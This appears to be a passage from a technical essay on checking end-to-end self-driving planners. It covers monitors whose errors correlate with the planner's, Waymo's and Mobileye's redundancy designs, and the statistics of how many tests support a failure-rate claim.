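*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses the failure rates of perception and the driving policy to model hazards at junctions, and finds that the policy's failure rate dominates. With two of its values, the probability of an accident is 0.00001 when perception is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. If perception fails in one encounter in 1,000, perfect perception would remove only about 9% of the risk, although each perception failure makes an accident 100 times as likely.

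### Explaining a plan and checking it

Decoded outputs can help explain a plan or check it, and the two uses need different evidence. The explanation "the car slowed because of the cyclist" is true only if the plan relied on the cyclist. A checker that can veto a plan needs accurate outputs, and the checker's errors must be sufficiently independent of the planner's. The planner doesn't have to use the outputs for this check to work. For example, PARA-Drive's boxes cannot explain its path, but a separate program could use them to reject a path that runs through a parked car.

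Linking an explanation to the network's internal vectors does not show that the planner relied on what the explanation describes. *Hint-AD* trains a language model to take UniAD's or VAD's vectors as input and state how many objects they represent, where the objects are and how fast they are moving. This should make its descriptions more faithful to what the network has detected. But human annotators wrote the explanations it is trained on, so it learns the reasons a person would give for the car's behaviour, which may not be what the planner relied on.

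For a checker, the important quantity is

P(unsafe path gets through) = P(path is unsafe) × P(checker misses it, given that it is unsafe)

If the planner and the checker depend on the same detections, the last probability can be high exactly when the planner is wrong. A missed pedestrian may lead the planner to choose a dangerous path and also keep the checker from rejecting it. A false detection may instead cause the checker to veto a safe path and make the car brake unnecessarily.

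Xiong and colleagues measured this dependence. They first used a simple rule that compares the planned path with the planner's forecasts for other road users. Its alarms were mostly correct, but it caught only 45% to 61% of collisions. They then trained a small network to estimate collision risk from the planner's internal vectors and the decoded forecasts. The table shows how many collisions the network caught when they allowed false alarms on 10% of safe plans.

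| Planner | Detected objects | Undetected objects |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.8% | 17.5% |
| VAD | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| GenAD | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| SparseDrive | 72.9% | 77.6% |

An alarm raised at random would catch 10%, so the monitor was of little use when UniAD had missed the object. Xiong and colleagues point out that UniAD passes on only the objects it tracks. VAD passes on all its object queries, including those without a box, which may explain VAD's better result. The UniAD figure is rough because it is based on only about 40 collisions.

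A version of the monitor that used only the vectors ranked collisions with undetected objects almost as well as the others. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry information about objects the planner did not detect. If so, the display omits that information, but the monitor may have recognised risky types of scene rather than the objects.

The monitor was useful despite these gaps. When its alarms triggered a full stop, UniAD's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. On ordinary drives, however, it caught only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes when limited to one false alarm every two minutes.

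Using a separate sensor can make a checker's errors more independent of the driving network's. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a rule-based guard that limits a learned driver's throttle, brake and steering. The guard uses radar, which can detect obstacles that the camera network misses. In unusual simulated scenarios, it reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. It could not propose a safe path of its own, so it sometimes stopped the car until the test timed out.

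Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes an arrangement in which a guardian checks the primary system's prediction and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong result is at most about 3ε², or three in a million for ε = 1/1,000. If the guardian missed half of the primary system's errors because both used the same faulty detection, that probability would be at least one in 2,000.

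### Developers' accounts of mixed interfaces

Waymo uses decoded outputs to check the planned path, but its planner also receives learned vectors. In December 2025, Waymo described one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned vectors, and a second that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. Both feed a decoder that plans the path, forecasts other road users' behaviour and produces signals for validating the path. A separate layer then checks the path.

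Waymo combines structured representations, such as objects and roads, with learned vectors. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called the structured representations correct but "not sufficient", and said that adding them to learned vectors makes real-time safety checks possible. He had earlier told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, so he considers any such set incomplete in the concept-bottleneck sense.

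Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the validation layer as an independent "hard backstop" that applies physical limits and traffic laws. But the decoder that plans the path also produces validation signals. If the layer depends on those signals, or on objects from the same sensor network, one perception error could affect both the path and the check. Waymo does not report in either account how often the planner and the validation layer fail together.

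Commercial interests also shape these statements. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company, which has a head start. GM's *Compound AI* likewise proposes keeping end-to-end training while restoring structure that engineers can inspect and validate.

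Mobileye goes further in separating its systems, building one model of the world from cameras and another from radar and lidar. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* argues that combining all the sensors gives a car only one model, however many sensors it has. Separate models should reduce shared errors, though both could still miss a hazard that is hard for every sensor to detect.

Guan and colleagues observe that public evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark results, not safety certificates. They expect practical systems to need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner.

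### How many tests a safety claim needs

Suppose an engineer inserts a stopped car into recorded scenes and counts a failure whenever the planned path does not respond safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent edits without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the engineer needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

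For p = 1/1,000, this gives 2,995 edits without a failure. If one edit fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 in total to support the same claim. By the same formula, the 54 safe scenarios with true observations would show only that the failure rate is below 5.4%, even if they were a random and independent sample.

Edits to the same scene do not count as independent tests. Guo and colleagues deleted 4,016 objects from only 81 frames, about 50 per frame. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests per frame and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 4,016 deletions would be equivalent to about 680 independent ones. Making 3,000 edits, each from a separate drive, would require about three times as many drives as nuScenes contains.

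A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, because a car that meets 20 such situations an hour could fail once every 50 hours. The bound also applies only to the kinds of scene in the sample, so edits made on dry roads in daylight provide no bound for snow at night.

Testing a planner and its checker together takes far more data than testing each separately. To show directly that both fail in fewer than one encounter in a million, a developer would need about three million independent encounters without a joint failure. If their failures were independent, the developer could test each one about 3,000 times without a failure and multiply the two bounds. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* relies on this advantage when it estimates that validating each sensor channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data. But the developer would then need evidence that the failures are independent,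 and a few thousand tests of each system could easily miss a rare condition that makes both fail.
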